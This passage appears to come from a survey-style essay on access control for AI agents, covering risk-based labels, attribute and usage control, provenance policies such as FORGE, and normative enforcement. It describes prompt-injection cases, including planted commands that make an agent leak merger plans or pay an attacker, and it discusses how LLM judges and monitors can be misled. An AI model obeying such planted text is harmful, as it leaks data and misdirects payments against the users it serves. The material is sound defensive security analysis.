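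Nicholls considers a similar objection, that an agent enforcing its own norms is just a policy-based system with its enforcement point moved inside the subject. Nicholls replies that the enforcer's location "is not the distinguishing feature" and that what matters is a random decision based on ordinary language. This reply gives up the property on which the theorem rests, the enforcer's location. Such decisions also don't require an enforcer inside the agent, because an office can have a language model outside the agent judge its requests.

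Elsewhere in the submission, Nicholls argues more convincingly that some norms lose part of their meaning in any formal language, because ordinary words don't have settled boundaries. A norm requiring an agent to share "only facts about the specific case" might be one. If so, labels can't fully express it because the norm is vague, and that would be true even if agents always complied.

### Ten norms at 90%

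Nicholls warns that small failures accumulate. If an agent has to follow ten norms and its compliance with each is 0.9, the chance that it follows all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The arithmetic is correct if the failures are independent, but they may not be. If the same planted command defeats all ten norms whenever it defeats one, the agent follows all ten 90% of the time. If the failures never coincide, every run has a failure and the agent never follows all ten. The ten separate rates therefore show only that the probability of following all ten is between 0 and 0.9.

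The calculation also assumes that the norms govern separate acts. An office might have one norm against emailing salary data and another against sending files to outside addresses. Both forbid emailing the salary file to an outside address. Suppose each norm alone would stop the agent 90% of the time. The agent then sends the file only if both norms fail. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if they fail independently and at most 0.1 if they don't, so adding the second norm can't increase the risk.

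Nicholls's two formulas disagree about this case. The decision formula multiplies the chances of failure and puts the agent's restraint at 99%. The formula for compound compliance multiplies the chances of success and gives 81%. (Strictly, an agent that sends the file breaks both norms at once, so the 0.9 has to mean the chance that a norm would have worked on its own.)

The submission's third product is harder to defend. Nicholls scores a system's security by multiplying the coverage of its outside checks, its agents' compliance and its ability to detect violations. The score is zero without detection, and Nicholls concludes that 95% compliance then leaves the same risk as no compliance. But given the same opportunities, a system with 95% compliance would have one-twentieth as many violations as one with none. Detection is well worth having, but compliance prevents leaks even without it.

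### A permission is not a prediction

The main problem with the decision formula is the word "allow". Suppose an agent's instructions forbid it to send an office's salary file, and it complies 97% of the time. The office still doesn't allow the agent to send the file, but if the agent has 200 opportunities a year to wrongly send it, the office should expect about six violations.

A label specifies what an agent is permitted to do, while a compliance probability is a prediction of what it will do. They change for different reasons. The HR manager can grant an agent a permission without making it more careful, and new tests can raise the estimate of its reliability from 0.97 to 0.999 without authorising it to see anybody's salary. If a permitted agent never uses its permission, neither the label nor the prediction was wrong.

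*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by Earlence Fernandes, Somesh Jha and others, bases its idea of security on this separation. It treats the model as an untrusted component and assumes nothing about how well it behaves. If the agent requests a forbidden action and the monitor blocks it, the agent has broken its norm, but no security violation has occurred because the system still enforced its policy.

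Nicholls makes the same distinction when giving practical advice. The approval agent's weakest norm requires it to verify another agent's summaries before acting on them, and Nicholls estimates that the agent complies with probability 0.45 under attack. Nicholls proposes adding a gate in code that requires human approval for every final decision, which works equally well whether that probability is 0.45 or 0.97.

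Still, labels have always depended partly on prediction. An organisation investigates people before it clears them to predict how they will behave. The prediction helps an officer choose the label, and after that the monitor only compares labels. Attempts to add risk to access control make prediction part of each decision, so the accuracy of the risk estimates matters.

A probability is calibrated if events rated 0.9, for example, happen about nine times in ten. Establishing calibration takes many trials. If an agent obeys a norm in all of 300 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time, provided that its future work resembles the tests, but attackers look for situations that differ from them.

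### The case for accepting risk

The idea of a risk budget for secrets came from the US military. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the Department of Defense, reported in 2004 that the classification system was so inflexible that people were working around it. Secrecy News' *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) gives some of the panel's examples: users treated images from Predator drones in Iraq as unclassified and protected them with improvised procedures, and officials gave documents too low a classification so they could carry them between meetings.

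JASON proposed setting a yearly limit on the loss the country could tolerate, in the form "we can afford to lose X secret and Y top secret documents", and then sharing information until the risk reached that limit. It rejected minimising risk as the aim, because the only way to have no risk is to stop all operations. The Washington Times (2004) quoted the complaint that the existing system had no "knob" for trading security against operational needs. JASON wanted to base decisions on transactional risk, the chance that a particular transaction would compromise the information.

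One version used tradable tokens, each representing the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance read one document, on screen only, for one day. JASON didn't provide a method for calculating that risk, so it left X, Y and the value of a token for others to determine.

### Fuzzy MLS

Researchers at IBM and the Department of Defense tried to fill them in. "MLS" stands for multi-level security, the military term for access control by levels and categories. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, defined the risk of letting a person read a file as

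risk = value of the information × probability of unauthorised disclosure.

Fuzzy MLS expresses Bell and LaPadula's read rule as a disclosure probability, which is 0 when the person's label dominates the file's and 1 when it doesn't. It then replaces the jump from 0 to 1 with a curve.

The probability has two parts. P₁ is the chance that the reader gives in to temptation and leaks the file, and P₂ covers accidental disclosure by somebody with little need for that category of information. The model treats the two as independent and combines them as P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂. To find P₁, take the person's clearance level sl and the file's level ol, and compute a temptation index:

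TI = a^(ol − sl) / (m − ol).

The index rises as the file becomes more sensitive and falls as the clearance rises. At level m it becomes infinite, because Cheng and colleagues thought that no machine should decide about files that sensitive. An S-shaped curve then turns the index into a probability:

P₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(TI − mid))).

Cheng and colleagues worked out a table with a = 10, m = 11, k = 1 and mid = 3. Take a person with clearance 5 who wants to read a file at level 6. The temptation index is 10 / 5 = 2, and P₁ = 1 / (1 + e) ≈ 0.269. They also suggested that each level is worth a times as much as the one below, so the value of the file is 10⁶ units. If P₂ is zero, the risk is about 269,000 units. The same person's risks for neighbouring levels are:

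| Level of the file | Temptation index | P₁ | Risk in units | Bell and LaPadula's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.048 | 481 | allow |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.056 | 5,555 | allow |
| 6 | 2.0 | 0.269 | 269,000 | refuse |
| 7 | 25 | almost 1 | 10,000,000 | refuse |

An organisation then sets a soft and a hard boundary for risk. It allows any request below the soft boundary and refuses any above the hard one. In between, it allows the request with precautions, such as closer auditing, and deducts the excess from the person's risk budget. With boundaries at 100,000 and 1,000,000 units, the person could read the file at level 6, which carries a risk of 169,000. In a crisis, the organisation could raise the boundaries without relabelling anything, which gives it the adjustable control that JASON wanted.

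The model multiplies the numbers, adds them up and deducts them from a budget, which a comparison of labels can't do. Because these calculations depend on the sizes of the numbers, wrong numbers do more damage than they would in a ranking.

The example numbers can't be realistic frequencies. P₁ never drops below 0.047, however small the temptation, so someone with the highest clearance who read 100 of the least tempting files would be expected to leak almost five. Cheng and colleagues called the assignment of probabilities a guess, as they said all access-control decisions are, and required only that the probability rise with the index. They expected organisations to tune the curve with experience. The prototype showed that a computer could make decisions this way, but not that the probabilities predicted leaks.

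The prototype is also a poor precedent for giving agents a risk budget. It was part of System S, IBM's experimental system for analysing streams of data, and Cheng and colleagues applied Fuzzy MLS only to reading by people, who can be held to account for a budget. Programs in the system kept ordinary labels. They could not read up, and only certified programs could write down. When a person used their budget to read a more sensitive result, a trusted program made a copy with a label unique to that person, so that the exception did not allow any other flow of information.

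### Labels with uncertainty built in

Fuzzy MLS still assumes that the levels are correct. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) replaces each level with a probability distribution. A document's label might give its sensitivity as between Secret and Top Secret, most likely near the middle. A person's clearance can also be a distribution, which is useful when an operation suddenly needs civilians and nobody has time to investigate them.

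They used beta distributions, a family of curves over a limited range that can lean towards either end. To set the curve, an official answers questions about how confident they are in a classification and whether it is more likely too high or too low. Or several qualified people each give a rating, and the system fits a curve to the average and spread of their ratings.

The risk calculation then averages over the distribution. Suppose a file is equally likely to belong at level 5 or level 6. With a = 10, its expected value is (10⁵ + 10⁶) / 2 = 550,000 units, whereas a single label of 5.5 would give about 316,000. Uncertainty about the level raises the calculated risk of reading the file, because an underestimate does much more harm than an overestimate.

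The distribution can also change with time. The target of an air strike is extremely sensitive an hour before the strike and hardly sensitive an hour after, while the pilot's name may need protection for years. Clark and colleagues provide templates for labels that drop in steps or decay gradually. A stepped label could open the payroll channel on payroll day, but it would do so whether or not the HR manager had asked.

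Probabilistic labels are therefore possible, and a detailed specification exists. They represent uncertainty about how sensitive a file is or how trustworthy a person is. They come from expert judgement, and Clark and colleagues didn't check them against actual disclosures. An agent's clearance could also have a distribution, but if it came from expert judgement, it would show the spread of opinion about the agent rather than how often the agent disobeys.

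### A judge that rates its own uncertainty

For AI agents, three researchers at Cisco moved the risk assessment from the file to the task. Fleming, Kundu and Kompella (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems*, start from task-based access control, under which an agent receives the permissions for one task and loses them when the task ends. Agents invent tasks that no administrator has foreseen, so a language model acts as judge:

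1. The agent describes its goal.
2. The judge lists the tools and operations that the goal requires.
3. It computes a risk score R for the task from scores that the organisation has given to each tool, for example by taking the highest.
4. It estimates its own uncertainty v about the plan, from 0 to 1.
5. If R or v exceeds its threshold, a person has to approve the plan. Otherwise the agent receives a temporary token for those operations.

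Fleming and colleagues illustrate their design with two made-up cases, using thresholds of 8.0 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. A plan to isolate a hacked database scores 9.5 for risk and 0.75 for uncertainty, so it goes to a security analyst. A plan to count new sales leads and post the total on Slack scores 3.0 and 0.10, so the agent proceeds alone. The researchers didn't test the design, and they leave calibration to future work.

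R measures how much is at stake, and v measures how unsure the judge is about its own plan, so neither is the probability that the agent complies. The agent could receive exactly the right permissions and still misuse them. Scoring a plan by its highest-scoring action also misses dangers that arise from combining actions. If reading the salary file scores 7 and sending an email scores 2, a plan to do both scores 7, even though the agent can send the salaries to a stranger only by doing both.

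Fleming and colleagues suggest estimating the uncertainty, v, by running the judge several times, or asking several different judges, and measuring how much the answers vary. This can reveal inconsistent judgments, but a planted sentence that misleads the judge in the same way every time produces consistent answers and a v near zero.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such judges "unpredictably probabilistic reference monitors". Security engineers accept probabilistic protection in cryptography because they can bound an attacker's chance of success under stated assumptions. Language models are unpredictable in that nobody has a comparable bound for when they read text that an attacker wrote. In Fleming and colleagues' design, ordinary software checks each call against the token, so the agent can't exceed the permissions it received, but it may have received permissions it shouldn't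 have.

### When the evidence stops applying

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) bases changes in an agent's permissions on evidence of its reliability. An organisation first sets a ceiling on what the agent may ever do. Below that ceiling, the agent's current authority depends on evidence that is valid and applies to present conditions, since a measurement of reliability can be accurate and still be useless for the decision at hand.

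Suppose a system lets a trading agent trade alone because it did well in tests under calm markets. If prices start to swing wildly, the test results are still valid for calm markets but no longer apply. The system might then lower the agent's trading limit or require a person to approve each trade, even though the agent hasn't changed. It can raise the agent's authority again, up to the ceiling, when suitable evidence becomes available.

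Each change in authority gets a new version number. If version 41 allowed an order that is still queued when version 42 takes effect, the enforcement point rejects the order, and the agent has to request permission again. This prevents orders from going through on outdated permission, a problem that can be hard to spot because nobody has edited the policy in the meantime.

Shajari compares states of authority much as the label model compares labels. One state contains another if it is at least as permissive in every respect. The order is partial because some states can't be ranked this way. For example, a higher trading limit with compulsory approval is more permissive in one respect than a lower limit without approval, but less permissive in another.

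The approach also handles Nicholls's two estimates. A compliance rate of 0.97 from ordinary use would stop counting as evidence once the agent had read untrusted material. The system could then withdraw the permission without determining whether the new rate was 0.60 or 0.45. It can use predictions to withdraw or restore authority, but not to raise it above what somebody has granted.

There is no probability to calibrate here, so the question is instead whether the evidence justifies the authority it supports, which depends on the rules people write for each field. Shajari tested an implementation with a simulated broker and checked that authority shrank, recovered and expired as the rules required. The tests covered one field and didn't measure whether the agent caused less harm, and Shajari makes no general claim that it would.

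### Soft labels

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes numeric *soft* labels, which would record how much information a model's answer contains about each labelled source, not the probability that an agent complies. They are an alternative to the cautious rule for labelling answers, which soon puts every label on everything. The idea comes from quantitative information flow, a branch of security theory that measures leaks in bits.

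Suppose an agent tells a colleague whether Cleo earns more than £50,000. If half the staff do, the answer carries one bit of information. If only one in a hundred does, the answer carries about 0.08 bits on average, because it will almost always be "no". But a "yes" would carry 6.6 bits and place Cleo in a very small group. A soft label that recorded the average would make the question look safer when few staff earn that much.

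Applying this to a language model would require estimating how much each document contributed to an answer. The paper suggests removing or altering one input at a time and observing how the agent's actions change, or tracing the influence through the model's internal workings. It presents all of this as open research, so there are not yet any soft labels for agents that could be calibrated. An estimate from altered inputs would also depend on which alterations the researchers tried, and could miss a command that takes effect only in particular circumstances.

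Even a perfect soft label would not measure compliance. For example, an agent that sends the whole salary file to the payroll firm on payroll day, at the HR manager's request, follows its instructions exactly even though it transfers all the information in the file.

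## What do rules over attributes and history add?

Fixed labels couldn't express the payroll rule because the comparison uses only two labels, and neither contains the date or the HR manager's request. Attribute-based access control (ABAC) adds the missing inputs. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it for US federal agencies as a method that grants or refuses a request by applying a policy to attributes of the subject, object, requested operation and environment. An attribute is a named value, such as a person's job title or a file's type. The environment covers facts that don't depend on the subject or object, such as the time or the current threat level.

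Suppose agent s asks to send object o. Write a for the details of the action and e for the environment. The office's rule becomes

permit(s, o, a, e) = (role(s) = payroll agent) ∧ (type(o) = salary file) ∧ (recipient(a) = payroll firm) ∧ payday(e) ∧ asked(e),

where ∧ means "and", payday(e) is true on payroll day, and asked(e) is true if the HR manager has asked for the transfer. This gives the right answer in all four situations in the payroll example, and nobody has to relabel the channel or start a separate session for each context. It leaves out the clause about web pages, which depends on what the agent has already read.

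Rules over attributes also need less upkeep than lists of permissions. In an example from Hu and colleagues, nurse practitioners in the cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. A new nurse gets access as soon as the hospital records her job and department, and nobody has to edit the rule or the files. In systems that attach permissions only to job roles, administrators have to create a narrow role for every combination of job, location and recent training if access depends on all three.

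### Labels as attributes

Labels can serve as attributes, with dominance as the rule. Jin, Krishnan and Sandhu (2012), in *A Unified Attribute-Based Access Control Model Covering DAC, MAC and RBAC*, worked this out in a formal model called ABACα. Every user, subject and object gets one attribute, whose value comes from a shared lattice of labels. The administrator then sets these rules:

- A subject s may read o if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
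- It may write to o if λ(o) ≥ λ(s).
- A user may start a subject with any label that the user's own label dominates.
- A subject may create an object only with a label that dominates the subject's own.
- Nobody may change an object's label.

The first two are Bell and LaPadula's secrecy rules, and the last is tranquility for objects. ABAC can therefore reproduce every decision based on fixed labels. But ABACα can't express the payroll rule, because its policies can refer only to subject and object attributes. Jin and colleagues left out environment attributes and attributes that change with use because the older models they wanted to reproduce didn't need them.

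The construction has a gap because ABACα also lets users change the labels of subjects they have already started. The constraint on these changes is the same one that applied at the start, and it compares the proposed label with the user's clearance, not with the subject's current label. A user can therefore lower a program from Secret to Unclassified after it has read a Secret file, which breaks the flow proof. An office that wants the flow guarantee has to turn this feature off, and Jin and colleagues list it as one that MAC doesn't need.

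### What a single request doesn't show

An office that replaces labels with ordinary ABAC can lose protection against leaks. Suppose one rule lets the agent read the salary file and another lets it email staff about social events. The agent reads the salaries and pastes them into a party invitation. Both requests satisfy their rules, and the email request doesn't show where the text came from. Labels would have stopped the email, because an agent with the salary file's label can't write to anything with a lower label.

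Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, objects that ABAC in general treats each access decision independently, while agents work in chains. One agent splits up a request, others retrieve the data, and another combines the results. Even if every retrieval was legitimate, someone still has to decide whether the person who asked may see the combination.

Joining the labels of combined data preserves all the restrictions on its parts, but the combination may need more. A list of names by staff number and a list of salaries by staff number could both be labeled Internal. The combined list would then also be labeled Internal, even though it reveals what everyone earns. An administrator can forbid a particular combination, as the Chinese Wall model does, but must anticipate it. Tallam regards the general problem as unsolved.

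Commercial agent systems already use rules over attributes. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, checks tool calls at a gateway against policies written in Cedar, Amazon's policy language. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) groups Cedar with systems that have little or no memory of earlier events and decide from identity, group membership and resource attributes. To make a decision depend on what the agent did earlier, a developer has to record that history elsewhere and supply it with the request.

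### Attributes that change with use

Usage control builds that record into the model. Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, combine three kinds of requirement:

- *Authorizations* are rules over attributes of the subject and object.
- *Obligations* are things somebody has to do, such as accepting a licence.
- *Conditions* concern the environment, such as the time of day.

They also add two features that traditional access control lacks. Under *continuity*, the system keeps checking during access and can withdraw it. Under *mutability*, using an object can change the attributes that later decisions depend on.

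These features complete the payroll rule. The agent has an attribute tainted(s), which starts as false and becomes true when the agent reads a web page, and the rule also requires "not tainted(s)". The monitor can also set asked(e) back to false after each transfer, so that each request from the HR manager authorises only one transfer. If a transfer is still running at midnight, the monitor can stop it.

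The tainted attribute works like a low-water mark with two levels of integrity, so even a harmless web page blocks the payroll. But the office can now choose which parts of the history matter and let a later event restore a permission.

Rules over attributes and history make the specification more complicated. In *Formal Model and Policy Specification of Usage Control*, Zhang, Parisi-Presicce and colleagues had to describe sequences of system states in temporal logic, which expresses statements about what happens over time. *Specifying a Usage Control System* identifies continuous control, obligations and concurrency as the difficult parts. Concurrency could easily cause an error in the payroll example. If two copies of the agent ask to send the file at the same moment, the monitor may find asked(e) true for both requests before either transfer resets it, and the firm gets the file twice.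 To prevent this, the monitor has to check and update the attribute in one indivisible step.

### Policies over a whole path

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose evaluating an agent's entire path, meaning the sequence of steps it has taken so far. They define each policy j as a function

π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1].

- A is the agent's identity, with details such as its registered purpose.
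- P_i is its path up to step i.
- s\* is the action it proposes next.
- Σ is a record shared by all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have seen confidential deals.

The output is supposed to be the probability that the action would violate the policy. The system combines these numbers into

v_i = 1 − ∏ (1 − π_j),

and intervenes if the result is too high, for instance by blocking the action or asking a person.

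Kaptein and colleagues argue that ordinary access control is the special case that ignores the path, the shared record and the details of the action, and that it therefore "cannot express context-dependent constraints". That is true of access control as they define it, a list of action types that each agent may perform, but not of access control in general. Their own system keeps a few running values rather than rereading the path at every step. These include the highest sensitivity of any data so far, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps. They say that these values give exactly the same results as the full path for all their example policies. Each value is an attribute that changes with use, so usage control can express those policies too.

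The argument works for any policy over paths. Let h(P) be the information about path P that the policy's decisions depend on, and suppose the monitor can update it after each step from its old value and the new step. Storing h(P) as an attribute then produces the same decisions as storing P. In the worst case h(P) is the whole path, which takes a lot of storage but can still be an attribute. The policies a monitor can enforce therefore depend on which facts it records.

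Their example policies also show how easily a rule over history can miss its purpose:

- One policy restricts agents to certain hours, but the system checks it before the task starts. A task that begins at 11:55 p.m. can continue past midnight.
- Another requires human approval before an external action, but accepts an approval anywhere in the path. Approval of a holiday notice would also unlock the salary file.
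- A third scores the risk of a leak by dividing the highest sensitivity seen so far by the maximum. At level 3 of 4 it returns 0.75, even if the outgoing message contains nothing sensitive.

The 0.75 is not based on how often such messages leak data, so treating it as a probability would again confuse permission with prediction. Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments and leave calibration unresolved.

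### Policies over provenance

The approval policy fails because it checks only whether an approval came earlier, while the office needs to know whether that approval was for this particular transfer. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, the successor to their Policy Compiler for Agentic Systems, to check such connections. It records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. The history behind an action is called its provenance.

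Administrators write the rules in Datalog, a logical language for querying databases. The following rules stop an agent from sending secrets outside after it has read untrusted text:

- An event is tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event.
- An event carries a secret if it is sensitive input, or if it depends on an event that carries a secret.
- Deny any external message that is tainted and carries a secret.

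The first two rules refer to themselves, so they follow influence through any number of steps and across several agents. FORGE can also require events in a certain order. In one case study, a coding agent could publish its code only after security scans had covered its most recent edits.

The graph doesn't show what happens inside a language model. FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on every message in the history it received, which is the cautious rule that spreads labels so quickly. A provenance policy can still be more precise than a label on the whole context, because it can check each part of a call separately, such as where the recipient's address came from.

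FORGE enforces its policy as long as every relevant action passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. An action that uses a raw network connection, for example, bypasses the monitor. The policy must also match what the office intends. A language model can translate written instructions into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues warn that it may drop a clause or invent one, so somebody has to check the result.

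### How FORGE performed

In the simplest test, a GPT-4.1-mini agent had to summarise a document that contained a planted command. The agent's prompt forbade leaks, but the command was disguised as part of a compliance audit, and the agent sent top-secret merger plans to the attacker in all five runs. With FORGE enforcing either Bell and LaPadula's rules or the rules about tainted secrets, the agent leaked nothing and still completed every harmless task. These results show that the mechanism can work, but five runs with one attack are too few to establish a failure rate.

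Another test used a team of agents that searches US drug labels for evidence of side effects. The rules required each agent to get a supervisor's approval before retrieving label data. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised retrievals in 15 runs. With FORGE, they made none. All 15 runs reached the correct answer both with and without enforcement. FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mostly because agents tried to retrieve data, were refused, and then had to get approval and try again.

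FORGE raised agents' average success rate on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop. Palumbo and colleagues translated each business's written rules into Datalog and ran each task four times with each of three models. One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on the airline tasks, falling from 82.5% to 81.0%. Where FORGE blocked at least one action, the airline success rate rose by 31.1 percentage points. FORGE returns an explanation with each refusal, so the agent can correct its mistake.

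The AgentDojo results allow a direct comparison between two policies in the same enforcement system. One was the information-flow policy from FIDES, and the other was a provenance policy that checks whether the user requested the action's effect and whether its target comes from an acceptable source. All the agents used GPT-4o and saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results. The figures are averages over five rounds of the full benchmark:

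| Additional defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model preselects the tools | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The standard deviation between rounds was at most 3.4 points for tasks and 0.5 for attacks. Some of the successes in the last column were calls that FORGE had blocked. Without those, the rates are 0.3% for the FIDES policy and 0.2% for the provenance policy. The remaining successes affected only the agent's final reply to the user, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

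The provenance policy let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks as the FIDES policy with about the same protection. It can allow a call after the agent has read untrusted text if the call's details pass its checks, so reading a weather report needn't stop the agent from running payroll. But the comparison used AgentDojo's own agent without the hidden variables that help FIDES complete more tasks, so it isn't a fair test of FIDES as a whole. The agent also completed about a quarter fewer tasks under the provenance policy than with no enforcement.

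### Can a right ever leak?

FORGE can always decide a single request, because evaluating Datalog rules on a finite set of facts always finishes. It is much harder to determine whether an agent that can't read the salary file today could ever gain the right to read it through a series of permitted steps. Security theorists call this the safety problem.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's 1976 proof that no procedure can solve it for every system starts from a table that lists the rights of each subject over each object. Commands check for certain rights, and then add or remove rights or create and delete subjects and objects. The proof turns such a system into a computer:

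1. Each subject represents one cell of a Turing machine's tape, and the rights in the table record the symbols on the tape and the position of the machine's head.
2. Each step of the machine is a command, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject.
3. One last command grants the right in question, and it can run only if the machine has halted.

No procedure can always predict the leak, because it could then also predict whether any program will halt, which is impossible. The same result applies to a usage-control system whose rules can create subjects without limit, because the system can store the same table in its attributes.

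Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that the problem becomes solvable if no command can create anything, or if each command makes only one elementary change. Without creation, the table has a finite number of possible states, so a program can in principle search them all. The payroll rule has three true-or-false attributes that change (payday, asked and tainted), which gives eight states. If nothing resets tainted, an agent that has read a web page can reach only the four states where tainted is true, and the rule blocks the transfer in all of them. With 40 such attributes there would be about a trillion states, though a clever search may not need to visit them all.

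Agents often create files and start other agents, so forbidding creation may not be practical. Fixed labels avoid the difficulty because every new subject or object gets a label from a known set, and that label determines what the rules allow. An office that switches to rules over changing attributes can express more permissions, but it may no longer be able to prove in advance what access those rules will eventually allow. Tools can still check a Datalog policy for contradictions and redundant rules, but Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that these checks can be incomplete when the rules refer to themselves.

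### Who supplies the attributes?

Even a correct rule gives wrong answers if its inputs are wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest that organisations record their confidence in each attribute, based on who supplied it, how recent it is and how often somebody checks it. A protected clock is a good source for the date, but some airline rules in FORGE's tests rely on the reason a customer gives for cancelling a flight, so a customer can satisfy them by lying.

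Attributes can also go missing. Tallam reports a fault in a commercial AI platform that was supposed to confine each session to one workspace. When the gateway failed to link a session to its workspace, it silently fell back to a general login, which gave the user wider access than intended. No attacker was involved. The developers fixed the fault by making the gateway refuse the request when it could not make the link.

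No clock or database can establish whether an action serves the user's purpose. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, have a language model judge this and pass its judgments to fixed rules. For each tool call, the model answers five questions from a short list of permitted values:

- Does the user want an action, or only a conversation?
- Is the user's goal clear?
- Is the action risky?
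- Does the tool serve the goal?
- Does the user's request justify the details of the call?

In their example, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500, but a note planted in her transaction history contains an instruction to pay Eve. The model should judge that a payment tool serves Alice's goal but that her request doesn't justify paying Eve. The rules then block the call and return the reason, and the agent can pay Bob instead.

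Ma and colleagues tested MetaPermit on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. They compared it with CaMeL and with IPIGuard, which fixes a graph of permitted tool calls before the agent reads outside material. Each model faced 7,545 attacks, and the table shows how many succeeded and how often the agent still finished the user's task:

| Defence | Qwen3-235B: attacks | Qwen3-235B: tasks | MiniMax-M2.7: attacks | MiniMax-M2.7: tasks |
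|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 62.4% | 2.9% | 62.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.5% | 42.2% | 0.3% | 25.8% |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 42.0% | 0.9% | 30.3% |
| MetaPermit | 0.0% | 50.1% | 0.1% | 53.9% |

The 0.1% consists of six cases in which the attacker's text appeared only in the model's private reasoning, so no attack caused a tool call. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the benchmarks still counted 1.5% of attacks as successful. Losses in task completion were uneven, and on AgentDyn's GitHub tasks Qwen3-235B's completion rate fell from 69.1% to 19.2%. AgentDyn includes outside instructions that the agent may need to follow, and rules that compare each call with the user's original request can easily block the calls those instructions require.

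The rules always give the same answer for the same five values, but the model may produce different values each time it reads the same request. Ma and colleagues ran 50 requests through MiniMax-M2.7, 20 times each, and MetaPermit's final decision changed at least once for 29 of them. A model that answered "allow" or "deny" directly changed its decision for 34, so the fixed rules made decisions only slightly more consistent.

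Ma and colleagues also wrote planted text that revealed the rules and told the model which values to choose. None of 95 malicious calls got through, which is good evidence but compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%. In this test, the first answer changed to a value that favoured the attacker in 2.1% of calls, and the second did in 1.1%. Ma and colleagues say that outside text can't affect these two answers because they depend only on the user's request, but the model produces all five answers together after seeing earlier tool results. Either the planted text influenced the first two answers or the model was inconsistent, and an office couldn't rely on them in either case.

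Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, directly predict whether a user would let an agent share particular data. They asked 205 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share in various situations. For each request, participants could answer "always", "never", or a yes or no that applied only once. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones, their background and the decisions of similar people.

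The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. A program that approved every request would have been right 69.3% of the time, since 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions in the test were approvals. The predictor's most confident predictions were right 94.4% of the time, but they covered only 25.9% of the requests, and a person would have to decide the rest. The predictor also approved 15.2% of the requests that people had refused. Without any record of a person's earlier decisions, it was right 66.9% of the time.

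Even a perfect predictor would copy people's mistakes. When the assistant asked for data it didn't need and participants wrongly thought it was necessary, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. The test also left out the decisions that depend most on context, because Wu and colleagues kept only the "always" and "never" answers. In more than half of the cases, people had asked the assistant to check with them again next time.

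## What do norms add?

Labels and attribute rules only determine whether a request may go ahead. An agent that never sent anything would satisfy every payroll rule so far, but the staff wouldn't get paid. The office also needs the agent to send the salary file when the HR manager asks for it, and to correct the mistake if the file goes to the wrong place.

A norm can oblige an agent to act and, because the agent can break it, can also specify what the agent must do after breaking it. When a reference monitor refuses a request, no file is transferred, so there is no violation to remedy.

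In *Towards an Adaptive and Normative Multi-Agent System Metamodel and Language*, Viana, Lucena and Alencar (2021) describe a norm as having a type (obligation, permission or prohibition), an addressee, conditions under which it starts and stops applying, a set of states that it regulates, and rewards and punishments. Most of these have counterparts in an access rule, but the punishments don't.

### Preventing violations or responding to them

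Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot argued in 1993, in a passage quoted in *Normative Systems*, that law and computer systems can both be viewed as normative systems, in which what ought to happen can differ from what does happen. Designers can make violations impossible, which Jones and Sergot called regimentation, or they can let violations happen and respond to them.

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2006), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, use chess to illustrate the choice between preventing violations and responding to them. A chess program regiments the rules by not accepting illegal moves. At a tournament, a player can move a rook diagonally, and a referee has to notice and make the player take the move back. A reference monitor that compares labels works like the chess program, blocking forbidden actions before they happen.

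Responding to violations takes more norms. Grossi and colleagues adapt an example from organ transplants in Spain, where a *substantive* norm forbids the use of racial data in allocating organs. A *check* norm then requires inspectors to look for violations every two months, and a *reaction* norm requires them to fine a hospital that has used such data. If S is the set of norms that an institution wants to implement, then

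Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S)).

The institution regiments some norms and adds check and reaction norms for the rest. But inspectors can neglect their duties too, so somebody has to implement the new norms in the same way. The process ends when all the remaining norms are regimented or when nobody punishes violations of them, as with the rulings of a supreme court.

Grossi and colleagues thought one round would be enough for software because designers could program the referees to do their job. They added in a footnote that this might change if institutions delegated enforcement to outside agents. An office that uses one language model to check another is in roughly that position, because the checker may also fail to follow its instructions.

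Regimentation has drawbacks, however. A postal service could rule out damaged deliveries by making every courier wait while the customer opens the parcel, but deliveries would become slow and inconvenient. Requiring approval for every email would cause the same problems in an office.

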